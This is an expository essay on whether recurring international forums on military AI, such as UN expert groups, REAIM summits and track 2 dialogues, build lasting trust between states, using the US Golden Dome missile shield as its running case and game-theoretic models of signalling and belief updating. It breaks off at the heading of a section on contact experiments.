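# International forums on AI security: how repeated talks build trust between states, and whether it lasts

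## Misread intentions and the forums meant to correct them

Governments discuss the military and security uses of artificial intelligence in several kinds of recurring meeting. Some are United Nations bodies with a formal mandate. Others are summits hosted by individual governments, such as REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), or private dialogues among officials, academics and retired officers. The meetings produce declarations and draft texts, but their supporters also hope that governments that keep meeting will understand one another's AI programmes more accurately and act with less fear. That hope depends on whether the meetings change what states believe, and whether those changes outlast the people and political conditions that produced them.

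### One shield, two readings

The United States is building a missile shield called Golden Dome, which President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025, and AI is a large part of the plans. US officials describe the shield as a matter of defence and deterrence. General Michael Guetlein, who directs the programme, told a Senate subcommittee that it would protect American lives and "expand decision space" if deterrence failed (*Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America*, 2026). *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (Defense One, 2025) reports that Pentagon slides from an industry meeting in August 2025 included an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", and that one participant said software would have to sort dozens or hundreds of Russian or Chinese missiles much faster than people can.

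Beijing and Moscow see the same shield as part of a plan to strike first. They set out their reasoning in the *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. A shield too thin to stop a full attack may still stop a weakened one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has 400 missiles and its rival's shield can stop 50. If the state fires all 400, 350 get through. If the rival first destroys 350 of them on the ground, the shield can stop all the rest. Because fear of retaliation deters a first strike, a purely defensive system can make attack more tempting.

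AI makes intentions even harder to read. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that most military AI now in use supports human decisions rather than making its own. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, divides the work of these systems into describing a situation, predicting what may come next and recommending what to do. All three functions are as useful to an attacker as to a defender. Software that tracks mobile missile launchers gives earlier warning of a launch, but it also shows where to aim. In the slides, the Pentagon promised integration "left-right of launch", which Defense One explains as gathering and sharing intelligence long before an adversary fires anything. Three months earlier, China and Russia had objected to "left-of-launch defeat", meaning the destruction of missiles before they fly.

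Nothing on the public record proves that China and Russia are misreading the US Golden Dome shield when they call it a threat to stability. They object to the whole shield, including its interceptors in orbit, and do not single out its AI. They may be right about what it could do, or they may find the accusation useful without fully believing it. They renewed the accusation in May 2026, days after President Xi Jinping met Trump, as Wang reported in *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses ‘clear threat’ to stability*.

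In September 2026 Guetlein gave the first public details of how the Pentagon would carry out the plan. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that he said the priority was defence against attacks by "rogue" states and against surprise strikes on the national leadership. This aim is narrower than the one in Trump's order, which had also named "peer" adversaries, and it might reassure a Chinese planner a little if he believed it. But a government that wanted a first-strike advantage could say the same thing just as easily. Scholars call such statements cheap talk, and contrast them with costly signals, acts that a hostile government would find too expensive or risky to imitate.

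### Why software is harder to judge than missiles

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use this case to show that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained people can check against an objective standard. They find no equivalent for AI. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its inner workings, has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that nuclear inspectors never had to detect a violation from source code or a trained model, so their methods offer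 little to copy.

States can misread each other partly because some military capabilities are hard to see. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, reviewed the Golden Dome contract awards and found interceptors, spacecraft and launches, "things that can be photographed", but no rule connecting the sensor to the shooter. Yet Guetlein's Senate statement describes a coalition of companies already working on the command-and-control software. An analyst in Beijing who counted purchases could easily underestimate or overestimate how far along that software is. Large computing sites are easier to find, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that intelligence services may often locate the ones that matter. But some high-risk military uses may not depend on any easily detected site and could run on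 nominally civilian computers.

Software also changes quickly, while a missile's range stays much the same for years. Guetlein said in September 2026 that Golden Dome's command system could run "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as a threat accelerated. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the programme, complain that this does not settle who changes the level of automation. A rival has a harder problem, because what it learns about the system may be out of date within days, and satellites would not show the change.

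AI's range of uses can also make a state's intentions hard to read. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes AI as "omni-use" and lists the difficulty of drawing clear lines between acceptable and unacceptable applications among the obstacles to arms control. According to Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control*, Golden Dome's command system could migrate to US forces deployed overseas, whose missions go beyond defending American cities. Hersman, Younis and colleagues describe a similar problem with surveillance technology, where the state being watched cannot easily tell general monitoring from preparation for a strike.

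Governments could clear up some of this by talking, but they have reasons not to. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors* reported Guetlein as saying that hackers targeted the programme's contractors two days after his confirmation in July 2025, and that Pentagon leaders then told the programme to "go silent". The US Congress's budget office also asked for briefings on the system and was refused. AI adds another reason for secrecy. A state that opened its defence software to reassure a rival could weaken the system, because a rival that learns how a model works may also learn how to fool it. SIPRI lists such attacks, and the extraction of sensitive data, among the main weaknesses of military machine learning.

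### What a state can get wrong

In a security dilemma, one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which then responds in kind. If China builds more missiles to ensure that some can get through Golden Dome, the Pentagon can cite the build-up as proof that it needs the shield. Guetlein has already cited the expansion of Chinese and Russian arsenals in testimony as the reason for the programme, while Beijing and Moscow say the shield fuels an arms race.

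The term fits only where the steps are defensive. If a state wants the ability to strike first, its rival's fear is accurate, and better information will confirm it. In the policy brief *Trust by Design?*, Marijan (2025) expects voluntary reports on military AI to reassure other states that no secret destabilising programmes exist. The reports can do that only if there are no such programmes and other states believe the reports.

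A misperception is a mistaken belief about another state, and it can concern three different things.

- **Capability.** The research organisation RAND warned after a series of expert workshops that even a modest improvement in tracking enemy missiles could badly undermine a state's sense of security, as Government Executive (2018) reported. That fear may run ahead of the facts. To destroy a force of mobile launchers, an attacker would have to track them all at once, pass the locations to its weapons and strike before the launchers moved, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues. The essay adds that faster warning might even give leaders more time to think, and concedes that the evidence is too thin to settle the matter.
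- **Intention.** A state may take a shield for half of a first-strike plan, or take half of a first-strike plan for a shield.
- **Likely reaction.** SIPRI gives the example of an AI-assisted cyberattack on a space system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces. The attacker may think of it as a conventional operation, while the target responds as though its nuclear deterrent were under attack. This is inadvertent escalation: a state crosses a threshold that it did not know was there.

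A forum might correct one of these misreadings but not the others. For instance, engineers could persuade a foreign delegation that a tracking system performs poorly without changing the delegation's view of why it was built.

Trust is likewise distinct from predictability. Trust is one state's belief that another prefers mutual restraint to exploiting it. It comes in degrees and does not require friendship. A state is predictable when others can foresee what it will do, whatever its motives. Guetlein has said publicly that the first stage of Golden Dome should be complete by 2028 and the second by 2035. Chinese planners can believe both dates and plan around them while assuming the worst about the system's purpose. Marijan's definition of trust between states conflates the two, describing trust as an expectation that others will use AI in a "responsible and predictable way" and keep their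 commitments. Predictability is valuable because fewer surprises mean fewer rash responses, but a forum can make states more predictable without building trust between them.

### The claim as a chain

Many diplomats would accept Marijan's case for forums. She writes that repeated interactions in UN working groups, semi-official dialogues and coalitions such as REAIM can, over time, shift perceptions, build shared understanding and make states less likely to act on false assumptions about each other's AI. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Puscas writes that such measures, which are agreed practices such as notifications and hotlines, can similarly help to "adjust inaccurate perceptions".

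1. States meet repeatedly.
2. The people in the room gain better information, or change their views.
3. Their governments come to hold a different belief about the other state.
4. Those governments behave differently, and continue to do so.

Talks can fail to build lasting trust at any of several steps. Suspicion can prevent the meetings that might have eased it. China and Russia wrote in 2025 that US policy on missile defence and related weapons puts "hardly surmountable obstacles" in the way of nuclear arms control talks. Delegates who do meet may have nothing to tell each other. US defence officials were under orders not to discuss Golden Dome even at an American missile-defence symposium, so they would have had little to share with a Chinese counterpart. A delegate may be persuaded but write a report that nobody senior reads. A government may revise its opinion of a rival yet keep its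 weapons programme, because it has committed the money or is more worried about a third country. It may also change course for a few years, until an election or a crisis brings in people who never attended the meetings.

A state may also hold back a weapon because it is expensive or does not work, without changing its beliefs about other states. Restraint that follows a series of meetings is therefore weak evidence that the meetings changed beliefs and that those beliefs led to restraint, unless something else shows that beliefs changed in between.

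### The kinds of forum

In the same joint statement that condemned Golden Dome, China and Russia called for more cooperation on military AI, primarily in the UN-style expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. That group deals with weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, so software that only advises a commander is largely outside its scope. States' choice of forum therefore affects which fears they can discuss and who hears the answers.

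| Forum | Who attends | Who decides | What is public | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of governmental experts (GGE), as on autonomous weapons | Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), with observers | The parties, by consensus, so one objection blocks a decision | Working papers, draft texts, reports | A report, possibly with elements of a future agreement |
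| Open-ended working group (OEWG) | Any UN member state | Member states, usually by consensus | Most formal sessions and documents | A report or recommendations to the UN General Assembly |
| Summit coalition, such as REAIM | States, companies, researchers and civil society | Each state, by endorsing the final text or declining to | The final text and the list of endorsers | A non-binding declaration |
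| Track 1.5 dialogue | Non-officials, and officials in a personal capacity | Nobody on behalf of a state | Usually little, sometimes a summary | Ideas, personal contacts, proposals |
| Track 2 dialogue | Non-officials only | Nobody on behalf of a state | Varies; sometimes a joint paper | Ideas, personal contacts, proposals |

The number in "track" refers to distance from government, with track 1 meaning ordinary talks between officials. Some UN "groups of governmental experts" have a small fixed membership, while the one on autonomous weapons is open to every party to its treaty. That group's current mandate, which runs to the end of 2026, is to formulate "by consensus" a set of elements for an instrument, without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be binding, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026).

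Diplomats praise several of these forums as inclusive, and they use the word in two senses. One is that all states may take part. Some governments prefer the General Assembly to the CCW on this ground, partly because a right to attend is of little use to a government with nobody to send. Bruun and colleagues note that every state keeps a mission in New York, while some have none in Geneva, where the CCW meets.

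A forum can also be inclusive in the sense that people other than state representatives take part. This matters more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. Governments built the bomb, whereas private companies lead the development of AI, a difference that Fujimoto and Benz take from earlier work by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. A delegation without engineers may be unable to say what its own country's systems can do. A track 2 dialogue between American and Chinese scientists is inclusive in this sense, because all its participants are non-state, but it leaves out almost every country.

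## How words and costly acts change what one state believes about another

Governments come to any forum on military AI with opinions of their rivals, and a meeting can build trust only if something said or done there gives a government reason to revise its opinion. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, describes fairly exactly what counts as such a reason.

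### Trust as a probability

The standard account comes from the political scientist Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and a later book of his. He defines trust as the belief that a rival prefers mutual restraint to exploitation, and treats it as a probability. In his account, states are either trustworthy or untrustworthy, and each state knows its own type but has to guess the other's.

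Suppose two states must each decide whether to hold back a destabilising weapon (cooperate) or deploy it (defect). A trustworthy state values the four possible outcomes like this:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **It cooperates** | 4 | 0 |
| **It defects** | 3 | 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. A trustworthy state that was sure its rival would hold back would also hold back, because it would get 4 by doing so and only 3 by defecting. For an untrustworthy state these two payoffs are swapped, so it does better by defecting whatever its rival does.

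Let p be the probability that the rival is trustworthy, and assume that a trustworthy rival will cooperate and an untrustworthy one will always defect. Cooperating is then worth 4p on average, and defecting is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3.

A state that puts p at 0.6 therefore deploys the weapon even though it thinks its rival is probably trustworthy. If the rival is trustworthy and reasons the same way, both get 2 when they could have had 4. This is the security dilemma, and it arises here without either state making a mistake in its reasoning.

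The threshold depends on how much betrayal would hurt. If being exploited were worth −4 instead of 0, as it might be where a surprise attack could destroy a nuclear force, a state would need p to be at least 6/7. If it were worth 1, p would need to be only 1/2. A state that can survive betrayal needs less trust, so two governments can sometimes achieve restraint by limiting the damage either could do, even if their beliefs about each other don't change.

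Wheeler (2008) draws on the philosopher Martin Hollis to argue that a theory of this kind misses what trust is. Hollis held that trust means relying on the other side to give up chances to exploit you, which an actor that always pursues its own advantage can never really do. Kydd avoids this problem by defining a trustworthy state as one that prefers restraint. His definition leaves open where that preference comes from, so it can explain how others might find out that a state is trustworthy, but not how the state might become so.

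### What a statement is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It can be stated in terms of odds, where a probability of 0.5 is 1 to 1. The new odds that a rival is trustworthy equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a trustworthy state would do what the rival has just done divided by the chance that an untrustworthy state would do it.

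The numbers in this table are illustrative. Each row starts from a belief of 0.5.

| What the rival does | Chance if trustworthy | Chance if untrustworthy | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes one friendly statement | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Makes five independent friendly statements | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Reads out the same statement five times | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Omits an expected friendly statement | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
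| Performs one costly act | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Declines to perform the costly act | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Does something both types do equally often | any | the same | 0.50 |

Untrustworthy states make friendly statements nearly as often as trustworthy ones, so each statement multiplies the odds that a state is trustworthy by only 1.125. Five statements leave the probability just short of the 2/3 that the game requires. The costly act multiplies the odds by 4, because most trustworthy states would perform it and most untrustworthy ones would not. It is enough by itself to raise the probability well past 2/3.

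Leaving out a routine courtesy changes what other states believe much more than including it does. This may be part of why diplomats will argue for days over a phrase that conveys almost nothing when it appears.

The five statements count separately only if each one gave an untrustworthy state a new chance to act differently. If a ministry drafts one text and its delegates read it out at five meetings, anyone who heard the first reading could predict the other four, whether or not the state is trustworthy. Those four readings therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1, and belief stays at 0.53, where the first reading left it. Six independent statements would have raised it to 0.67, just over the threshold. Real diplomatic statements probably fall somewhere between these cases. A delegate who repeats a national position under hostile questioning, or after a change of minister, provides a little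 new evidence.

If peaceful and hostile states behave the same way, their behavior does not change what other states believe about them. For example, if a state planning a first strike would also endorse responsible AI, then even a hundred meetings at which every state endorses it will not change what any government believes about the others.

### Deals of the right size

Kydd's central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain that this condition should hold because both types lose equally when a rival exploits them, but only the untrustworthy type gives up a gain by cooperating. So there should be a level of risk at which a trustworthy state will cooperate and an untrustworthy one will not.

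An untrustworthy state can behave well over something small in order to cheat over something large. Kydd's model addresses this problem by having the two states play twice, with different stakes. Using the payoffs above, let the first deal be worth a fraction s of the main one, and suppose each state will cooperate on the main deal only if its rival cooperated on the first.

A trustworthy state that cooperates on the first deal expects a payoff of p(4s + 4) + 2(1 − p). If it defects, it expects p(3s + 2) + (1 − p)(2s + 2). When p is below the 2/3 threshold, cooperating is better as long as s is no more than 2p/(2 − 3p).

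An untrustworthy state can cheat at once, which is worth p(4s + 2) + (1 − p)(2s + 2), or pretend to be trustworthy and cheat later, which is worth p(3s + 4) + 2(1 − p). It prefers to cheat at once when s is at least 2p/(2 − p).

Between those two limits, only trustworthy states cooperate on the first deal, so cooperating proves that a state is trustworthy. With p at 1/3, the limits are 40 and 67 percent of the main deal's worth. If the first deal is worth less than that, hostile states will cooperate as well, and if it is worth more, no state will take the risk.

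The upper limit is above the lower one however small p is, which is the basis for Kydd's claim that trustworthy states can always reassure each other. But the window between the limits narrows quickly as p falls. When p is 1/10, the first deal must be worth between about 10.5 and 11.8 percent of the main one. No foreign ministry can measure the value of an arms agreement to within a percentage point, so deeply suspicious states may miss the window even though it exists. Much of what forums on military AI can agree on, such as general principles, probably requires states to give up so little that it falls below the window.

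The most commonly cited example for the theory is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced at the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by half a million troops, without asking for anything in return. Such a cut would have badly set back a Soviet leader who planned to expand into Western Europe. The history fits the theory, but so would many others, because models like this allow several patterns of behaviour and a determined reader can usually find one that matches.

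### Why belief fades

So far we have assumed that a rival's type is fixed, but it can change after an election, a coup or the appointment of a new defence minister. Suppose that each year there is a 20 percent chance that the rival's type is redrawn at random, with even odds of being trustworthy. Without new evidence, next year's estimate of the probability that the rival is trustworthy is then 0.8 times this year's, plus 0.1.

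A belief of 0.80 falls to 0.74 after one year, 0.69 after two and 0.65 after three. By then it is below the threshold, and a state that had been holding back its weapon would deploy it, although its rival has done nothing wrong and may not have changed.

This is the formal reason for meeting repeatedly, since each meeting is a chance to check whether the rival has changed. How much this helps depends on what happens there. If the rival makes one independent friendly statement a year, with the same weak ratio of 1.125, belief stays above 2/3 until the seventh year, more than twice as long as it would without the statements, but eventually settles at about 0.64. A second costly act at the end of the second year raises belief from 0.69 to 0.90 and keeps it above 2/3 for three more years.

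Some costly acts also bind a state after its intentions change. A new government cannot fire missiles that its predecessor scrapped. A restriction written into software is less binding, since the next government can remove it in an update.

Beliefs need not drift back towards the middle as they do in this example. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models a security dilemma in which each generation of players passes on to the next its private knowledge of how the other side behaved. Peaceful players offer costly reassurance selectively, after alarming experiences, and some hostile players imitate them. When there is even a small chance that the private history will leak, it becomes a public reputation, and the two sides can get stuck in lasting peace or lasting conflict. In this way, a leaked record of a confidential dialogue could matter much longer than anything its participants agreed.

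### When talk carries information

In the assurance game, a promise to cooperate is hard to trust because even a state that intends to defect wants its rival to expect cooperation. The defecting state gets 3 if its rival cooperates and 2 if it does not. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such promises should change nothing. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, present his argument but do not fully accept it. They note that people seem to lie less than the theory predicts, and they suspect that talk would help considerably in getting two hunters to hunt the stag together. They consider a message credible when the speaker wants others to believe it only if it is true. Several conditions can bring diplomatic talk closer to that standard.

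One state can believe another's words when both want the listener to be accurately informed. An air force running an exercise, for example, usually wants its neighbour to know that it is an exercise, so a plain announcement is enough. When interests overlap only partly, talk can still inform, but less precisely. Crawford and Sobel proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that a speaker with some reason to exaggerate can credibly report only which of several broad ranges the truth lies in. The closer the two sides' preferences, the more informative the report can be.

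In the best-known worked example, the hidden fact is a number between 0 and 1, every value is equally likely, and each side's loss from an error is the square of the error's size. Suppose the number is the quality of a state's missile-tracking software, and the state wants its rival to think it is 0.1 better than it is. The state can then credibly convey only whether the number is below or above 0.3. With any finer scale, it would be tempted to report a higher category than the true one. If it wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, it could credibly convey nothing. A delegation that offers only vague assurances about its AI may therefore be giving as much information as others could believe.

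Talk can help in an arms race even when peaceful words prove little about the speaker. Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* describes three kinds of state. Normal states arm only if they are almost sure that the other side will, very tough states always arm, and fairly tough states want to do whatever the other side does. Normal and very tough states both gain from sending conciliatory messages, because both want the rival to stay unarmed. Fairly tough states care most about knowing what the rival will do, and they identify themselves by speaking more harshly. Two normal states that exchange conciliatory messages can be confident enough not to arm, as long as very tough states are rare. The model also has "babbling" equilibria, in which states ignore each other's messages and so have no reason to send meaningful ones.

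Conversation can also have an advantage over published statements. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) cites a proof by Aumann and Sergiu Hart that some information can come out only through discussion, because one side will reveal it only after the other has revealed something first. A forum loses this advantage if delegates just read prepared texts in turn.

States that deal with each other repeatedly have a reputation to lose if they lie. Suppose that a successful lie is worth 3 to a state, that being believed is worth 1 at every later meeting, and that each meeting has a probability q of being followed by another. The expected future value of being believed is then q/(1 − q). This is 4 when q = 0.8, so the state does better by being honest, but only about 2.3 when q = 0.7, so it does better by lying. Members of a forum therefore have less reason to tell the truth when its mandate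 is about to expire. A state that is honest only because it fears the consequences of lying is predictable rather than trustworthy. The calculation assumes that others will eventually discover the lie, which may take years when it concerns software.

Damage to reputation is one of several possible penalties for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* shows that any such penalty turns cheap talk into a form of costly signal. Speakers with modest claims then reveal the truth, while those at the top of the scale still make the same inflated claims as one another.

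Domestic politics can make a state's promises more credible. Fearon, in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), distinguishes leaders who sink costs, by paying in advance for something such as a troop mobilisation, from leaders who tie their hands, by making a public commitment that voters or a legislature will punish them for breaking. A promise made in a parliament can therefore be more credible than the same promise made in a closed seminar. Firms may have a similar effect. According to *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, a leader's plain statement of intent becomes credible when companies respond by making expensive preparations for cooperation, because a false statement would then do damage at home.

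Some evidence suggests that politicians respond to such signals. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament and found that both kinds of signal affected their judgements of a foreign leader's resolve, meaning whether the leader would carry out a threat. But resolve is different from trustworthiness, and a state that is convinced of a rival's resolve can trust it less as a result.

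Some messages are hard to fake. *Signaling Games* (2007) describes games in which each type of player has a signal that no other type can send. Technical detail can come close to such a signal. An engineer who has built a system that requires human approval before it fires can answer questions about delays, false alarms and operators who stopped paying attention, which an official with a prepared brief probably cannot. Such answers show that the system exists and that somebody has tested it, though a hostile state could also build one. Practical measures on AI might supply this kind of detail.

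In theory, if a state could prove its good conduct but stayed silent, others could infer that it had something to hide. This inference does not work well in practice because governments have too many other reasons for silence. For example, a Chinese analyst could not safely infer anything about American intentions from the Pentagon's silence about Golden Dome.

### What observers do with the evidence

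Bayes' rule gives the right answer only if the numbers put into it are right. Robert Jervis, who founded much of the study of misperception between states, argued that decision makers tend to fit new information into the theories they already hold, and that these theories largely determine what they notice. He thought this was sometimes reasonable. Nobody can interpret a satellite photograph or a diplomatic note without some theory of what the other side is doing.

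The costly act in the earlier table shows how this can defeat reassurance. It raised belief to 0.8 because the observer thought an untrustworthy state would perform it only 15 percent of the time. An observer convinced of a rival's cunning may put the figure at 50 percent, reasoning that a clever enemy would accept some loss to lull its victim. The likelihood ratio then falls from 4 to 1.2, and the same act raises belief only to 0.55. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* argues that states with compatible aims often fail to cooperate because distrust leads policymakers to dismiss the other side's cooperative proposals. It recommends a series of limited agreements, each of which tests good faith at little risk. This is close to Kydd's advice, but it depends on observers letting the results change their beliefs.

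In *War and Misperception*, Jervis separates mistakes about a state's motives from mistakes about the situation it faces. When a rival does something unexpected and unwelcome, decision makers usually conclude that they misjudged its motives rather than its situation. If China automated part of its missile force because it feared losing communications in an attack, American officials might think China had become more aggressive, when in fact its circumstances had changed.

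Keren Yarhi-Milo used about 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study which evidence governments relied on when assessing their adversaries. Her cases were British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, the Carter administration's assessments of the Soviet Union as détente collapsed, and the Reagan administration's at the end of the Cold War. If the theory of costly signals accurately described how governments think, leaders and analysts should have paid most attention to acts that a hostile state would avoid, such as withdrawing from a foreign war or joining a binding agreement.

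Political leaders often gave most weight to information that was vivid or that suited their existing views, including impressions from personal meetings, and sometimes ignored costly signals. Intelligence agencies tended to concentrate on the adversary's weapons, which they were organised to count, and inferred its intentions from those. So leaders and their own analysts could reach different conclusions about the same rival because they relied on different evidence.

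This fits the theory poorly, and it is both good and bad for forums. It implies that a face-to-face meeting can change the beliefs of a leader who would have ignored a troop withdrawal, but also that the new beliefs may have little to do with the truth. Neville Chamberlain, for example, came home from his first meeting with Adolf Hitler in September 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word. The agencies' habit of counting weapons will also work poorly for software.

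### The realist objection

Offensive realists, among them John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato, doubt that words or costly acts can build trust that a state can rely on. They argue that nobody can see another government's intentions, that peaceful intentions may later turn hostile, and that no world government will rescue a state that guesses wrong. A prudent state should therefore assume the worst. According to Yoder and Haynes, these writers also think that useful signals hardly ever exist in practice, because offering reassurance is too dangerous even for peaceful states when states are frightened, while hostile states can also offer it at little risk when states feel safe.

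Kydd's model gives a partial answer, because a state in it does not need certainty to cooperate, only a probability above its threshold. At p = 0.8 in the assurance game, cooperating is worth 3.2 on average and defecting 2.8, so a state that defects because it always assumes the worst gets a lower average payoff. Yoder and Haynes conclude that rational states cannot simply ignore informative signals, and that offensive realism is incoherent as a theory of rational behaviour.

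The point about change is harder to answer. In the decay example, a 20 percent yearly chance of a new type left trust usable for two years. At 50 percent, belief would fall from 0.8 to 0.65 within one year. The length of the commitment also matters, because even at 20 percent, a belief of 0.8 about today's government implies a belief of only 0.53 about the government ten years from now. Realists have a good case against relying on present trust to give up a capability that would take ten years to rebuild, but a much weaker case against a measure that a state could reverse in a month.

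Yoder and Haynes also tested how people behave by having 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates at Purdue University, play a two-round game like Kydd's for money. This produced 8,046 observations. In each game, the computer paired two players at random, privately assigned each to be "benign" or "hostile", and told both the chance that the other was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The first-round stakes ranged from a fifth of the second-round stakes to twice as much. With these payoffs, believing there was a one in two chance that the other player was benign was enough to justify a benign player's cooperation.

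The mechanism worked in the direction Kydd predicted. Benign players sent fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative signals when first-round stakes were lowest and nearly 85 percent when stakes were highest. Players also raised their trust more after costlier signals. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when first-round stakes were intermediate.

But benign pairs cooperated far less than the model predicts. Across all levels of trust combined, their best cooperation rate was just over 40 percent. Even with high initial trust, it reached only 54 percent, while the model predicts 100. When initial trust was low, benign pairs failed to cooperate between 60 and 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Kydd had written that the initial level of mistrust need not matter, but it did for these players.

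Much of the shortfall seems to have come from people who thought like realists and earned less as a result. In conditions where a benign player should have cooperated in the first round, 43 percent of choices were defections. With high trust and first-round stakes at 0.6, cooperating earned an average of $0.91 and defecting $0.65. The defectors also learned less about their partners, guessing their type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the cooperators.

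The experiment tested students playing for a dollar rather than foreign ministers, and Yoder and Haynes allow that experienced officials might behave more as the model predicts. The design also left out most of what a forum provides. The players could not talk, and they faced a new random partner in every game, so they could not learn about the same counterpart over time.

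## How meetings change delegates, and whether that reaches their governments

The evidence from a forum reaches only a few people, such as a diplomat with instructions, perhaps a colonel, and in unofficial talks a retired ambassador or a computer scientist. Game theorists usually simplify this by treating a state as a single actor that revises a probability when it sees evidence. A meeting can change what the delegates believe, but their government's belief changes only if they bring the new view home and somebody with authority accepts it. Researchers call this second step transfer, and they know much less about it than about how meetings change delegates.

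### Copying, conforming and being persuaded

Socialisation is a change in a participant's habits, views or concern for standing that comes from belonging to a group. In *Social States*, Johnston distinguishes three ways it can happen and looks for each among Chinese diplomats who worked in international security bodies between 1980 and 2000.

In mimicking, newcomers copy others because they don't yet know how to behave. China had few arms control specialists when it joined the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, in 1980. Its delegates learned to write working papers and use the procedures, and in 1997 the foreign ministry set up a department for arms control. Beijing now had officials whose careers depended on arms control continuing to matter, though these changes hadn't required anyone to think better of the United States.

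Social influence works through praise and embarrassment, so a delegate who conforms in public may still disagree in private. Johnston's main example is the treaty banning all nuclear tests, which China signed in 1996. China had tested about 45 times and the United States more than a thousand, so a ban preserved a large American lead, and no one offered Beijing anything of similar value in return. Johnston concludes that China signed largely to avoid being seen as the state that wrecked a treaty most of the world wanted. China did not ratify the treaty, which is roughly what one would expect if it cared more about how other states saw it than about the case for a ban, although the US Senate's rejection of the treaty in 1999 also gave Beijing a reason to wait.

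Johnston's evidence for persuasion, meaning a change in what someone privately thinks, comes from the ASEAN Regional Forum, an Asian security meeting founded in 1994. Chinese officials arrived suspecting that the United States would use it against China. Within a few years, some of those who handled the forum were arguing inside their own ministry for multilateral security talks, and in 1997 China co-hosted a meeting on confidence-building measures. Johnston doubts that this was just a performance, since the officials most exposed to the forum seemed to change their views the most and material incentives had not changed much. But he relies heavily on interviews with a small group, and a ministry that was already warming to the forum might have assigned sympathetic people to it.

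Copied procedures can stay in use after the people who copied them leave. Social influence can act directly on a government, because a minister can fear isolation without having attended the meeting or trusting anyone who did. It stops working when the government no longer cares what the other participants think. Only persuasion changes beliefs about the other state, but it starts with a handful of mid-level officials, so it depends most on their passing those beliefs on to their governments.

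### Reading a face

Marcus Holmes, in *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018), draws on neuroscience to explain why a meeting might persuade someone when a letter would not. He argues that people in the same room unconsciously simulate each other's expressions and movements, which gives them a sense of each other's intentions. Nicholas Wheeler adds in *Trusting Enemies* (2018) that two leaders who meet repeatedly can form a bond, after which each stops examining the other's every move for a trick. In a 2020 article, Holmes and Wheeler drew on the sociologist Randall Collins to argue that such an encounter needs physical presence, a barrier to outsiders, a common focus of attention and a shared mood. A UN plenary with prepared statements provides physical presence but little of the other three.

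Scholars who argue that meetings build trust rely mostly on case histories, and the best-known one is hard to interpret. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came to trust each other over several summits from 1985, but in the same years Gorbachev also agreed to scrap missiles and announced troop cuts, which would have reassured Reagan even if the two had never met. People may also be poor at judging sincerity. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the judgements of more than 24,000 people and found that these people correctly told lies from truths about 54 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Most of them were watching or listening to strangers, so experienced negotiators may do better with someone they know.

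Even an accurate reading of a leader can mislead. India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, travelled to Lahore in February 1999 to meet his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif, and the two got on well. Pakistani troops were already moving into Indian-held positions near Kargil, and by May the two countries were fighting there. Whether Sharif knew about the troop movements is still disputed. If he did not, Vajpayee may have judged him correctly and still misjudged what Pakistan would do.

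### What contact experiments found

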